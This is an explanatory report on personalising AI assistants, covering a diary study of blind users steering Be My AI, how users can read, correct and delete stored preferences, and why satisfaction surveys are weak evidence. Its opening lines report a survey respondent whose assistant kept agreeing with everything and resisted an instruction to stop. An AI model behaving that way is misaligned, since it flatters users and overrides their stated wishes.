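Of these people, 83 per cent wanted more useful practical help, 40 per cent wanted emotional support or company, and 19 per cent wanted the assistant to challenge them more. One had given an assistant a clear instruction to stop agreeing with everything, but found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

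*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of how 11 blind people customised Be My AI, an app feature that describes photographs and answers questions about them, while they were in the middle of other tasks. In a laboratory session, the researchers taught them several ways to steer its answers, such as asking for less detail, stating a goal or replying "helpful" or "not helpful". Participants then used the app for ten days and submitted 363 conversations.

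Most often, people just asked questions. One person said about customising, "I don't think it will come natural", and compared using the app to searching on Google. The app's answers were long, with a median total of 160 words per conversation, compared with 10 from the user. Even so, people often asked for the particular fact they needed rather than for shorter answers in general.

One-word feedback was the easiest technique, but in the laboratory more than half of the participants preferred not to use it because it was too vague. "Helpful on what?" one asked. Another replied "helpful" to a description that hadn't been enough for her to find the door. She may have wanted to be polite in front of the researchers, but a system trained on her reply would have learned the wrong thing. In the diaries, people tended to give a reason for their praise or criticism, which is more informative than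 a thumbs-up.

Stating a goal became more popular with practice. In the laboratory, two participants thought it unnecessary because they could ask directly how much sodium a product contained. Both used it repeatedly at home and later named it as a favourite because it let the app work out which details mattered. Their initial difficulty came from habit and disappeared within days.

Some difficulties remained. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea of finding an object by describing how it looked, but they did this in only 6.6 per cent of the diary conversations. One couldn't describe her own keychain because she didn't know what it looked like. Sighted users would seldom lack this knowledge, so her case is weak evidence about articulation in general. But a photograph of the keychain would supply details that rewording could not.

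How much detail people wanted also depended on the situation, so no single length setting would have suited every case. In an unfamiliar room, they valued detail because it helped them picture their surroundings. At home, a participant looking for her television remote wanted to know only whether it was in the photograph.

The study had only 11 participants. The researchers paid them and encouraged them to experiment, so the study probably overstates how often people would customise on their own. But Be My AI doesn't save preferences between conversations, and people might put more effort into customising it if it did.

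### Reading, correcting and deleting a preference

The products' current methods give users more control over the stored information than a user embedding would.

| What the user wants to do | Custom instructions | Memory | User embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | Open the settings | Open the settings or ask the chatbot | Impossible, since it is a list of numbers |
| Correct it | Rewrite the text | Edit it, or tell the chatbot to forget something | Give more ratings and wait for the developer to update it |
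| Move it to another product | Copy the text | Copy the text | Works only with the model that learned it |
| Delete it | Clear the text | Delete the saved information | Possible if the developer offers it |

Suppose a system wrongly infers that Nadia likes long answers. If the inference is written in her memory summary, she can find and delete the sentence. If it is stored in an embedding, she will notice only that the answers are too long, and she won't know whether the cause is the embedding, the model or her question.

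Written instructions don't give users complete control, however. When somebody changes their ChatGPT instructions, the old version stays in the history of earlier conversations until they delete those conversations. Deleting an account removes the instructions within 30 days, but OpenAI may keep chat records that no longer identify the person. Clearing the instructions also doesn't undo any general training already done on them.

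Users also can't see all of the text that affects them. Neumann and colleagues point out that custom instructions rank below the company's own system prompt, which most companies keep confidential and can change at any time. In July 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, added and removed instructions about political incorrectness within a week. Even when a company publishes its prompt, users have to guess at the effects, because a model doesn't always follow its instructions. Nadia can read "keep it short" in her own instructions, but she can't see how much it influenced a particular answer.

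### Why use and satisfaction are weak evidence

Personalisation changes the answers people get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and also put those questions to the same models with no user information. When asked to suggest five companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent without user information, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in people's own accounts. The survey did not measure whether people preferred the more varied suggestions, so it does not show whether personalisation made the answers suit them better.

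Users' satisfaction is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show that the assistant has applied their preferences. In Skjuve and colleagues' survey, 79 per cent of respondents said that customising had made the AI more helpful in practical ways. But all respondents had chosen to customise it, and people who had tried and stopped were less likely to take part. Skjuve and colleagues also cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. Some users may therefore be happier with a customised assistant even if its answers are no better.

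Companies' usage records have a similar gap. They can show that people with custom instructions send more messages, but keen users may be more likely to write instructions. To measure the effect, a company could answer a random sample of requests twice, once with the user's instructions and once without, and ask which answer the user preferred without saying which was which. A third answer, written with another user's instructions, would show whether the benefit depended on the instructions being the user's own. Neither Simo's post nor any of these surveys includes such a comparison.
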